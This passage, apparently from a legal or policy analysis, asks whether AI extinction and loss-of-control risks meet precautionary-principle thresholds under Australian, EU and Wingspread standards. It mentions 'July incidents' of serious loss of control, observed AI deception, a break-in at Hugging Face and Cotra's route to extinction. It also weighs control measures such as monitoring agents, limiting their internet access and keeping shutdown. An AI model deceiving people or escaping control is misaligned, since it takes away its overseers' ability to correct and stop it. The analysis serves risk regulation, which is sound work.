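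Whether extinction meets the Rio wording depends on how a court reads "threats". The danger is hard to call "far-fetched or fanciful", Osborn's phrase in the Brown Mountain case, because many qualified researchers have described it in detail and parts of their account have now happened. The trigger might also be met under Preston's approach, because he accepts weaker evidence when the harm is graver. If a threat means a likelihood, as the South Australian court once held, extinction would fail the test, since even the median AI expert in the tournament gave it only a 3% chance. The better view is that the trigger is arguably met, because of the theory and the incidents rather than the experts' alarm.

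EU law would distinguish more sharply between the two dangers. The reports on the July incidents would support a finding that serious loss of control is a real risk, provided an expert assessment also covered how agents behave in ordinary use, with the usual filters on. Developers hold much of that information, but the authorities could start with the reports developers submit to the AI Office under the Code of Practice. As with biological misuse, a developer's own rating would be only as reliable as the tests behind it.

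The risk of extinction from AI would probably not meet the EU standard at present. The restriction on leaf sprays survived because the Commission could describe a reasonable route from the spray to the bees. Cotra also describes a route to extinction, but most of its stages depend on guesses about how future models, companies and governments will behave. A court that followed *Pfizer* could accept the observed deception as scientific evidence and still treat the rest of the route as conjecture.

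The Wingspread statement would cover both a threat to hospital patients and a threat to everyone. The break-in at Hugging Face would not count as harm in itself, because it harmed neither health nor the environment. Developers could not prove that their systems will never escape control, and nobody can yet prove that they will.

A government may not need the extinction argument to justify most of the measures it is likely to consider. Monitoring agents during tests, restricting their internet access and keeping a reliable way to shut them down would reduce the risk of both extinction and serious incidents, and the risk of serious incidents alone justifies these measures. The argument matters much more for a long pause in development, because few courts would consider a pause proportionate to the risk of another incident like July's.
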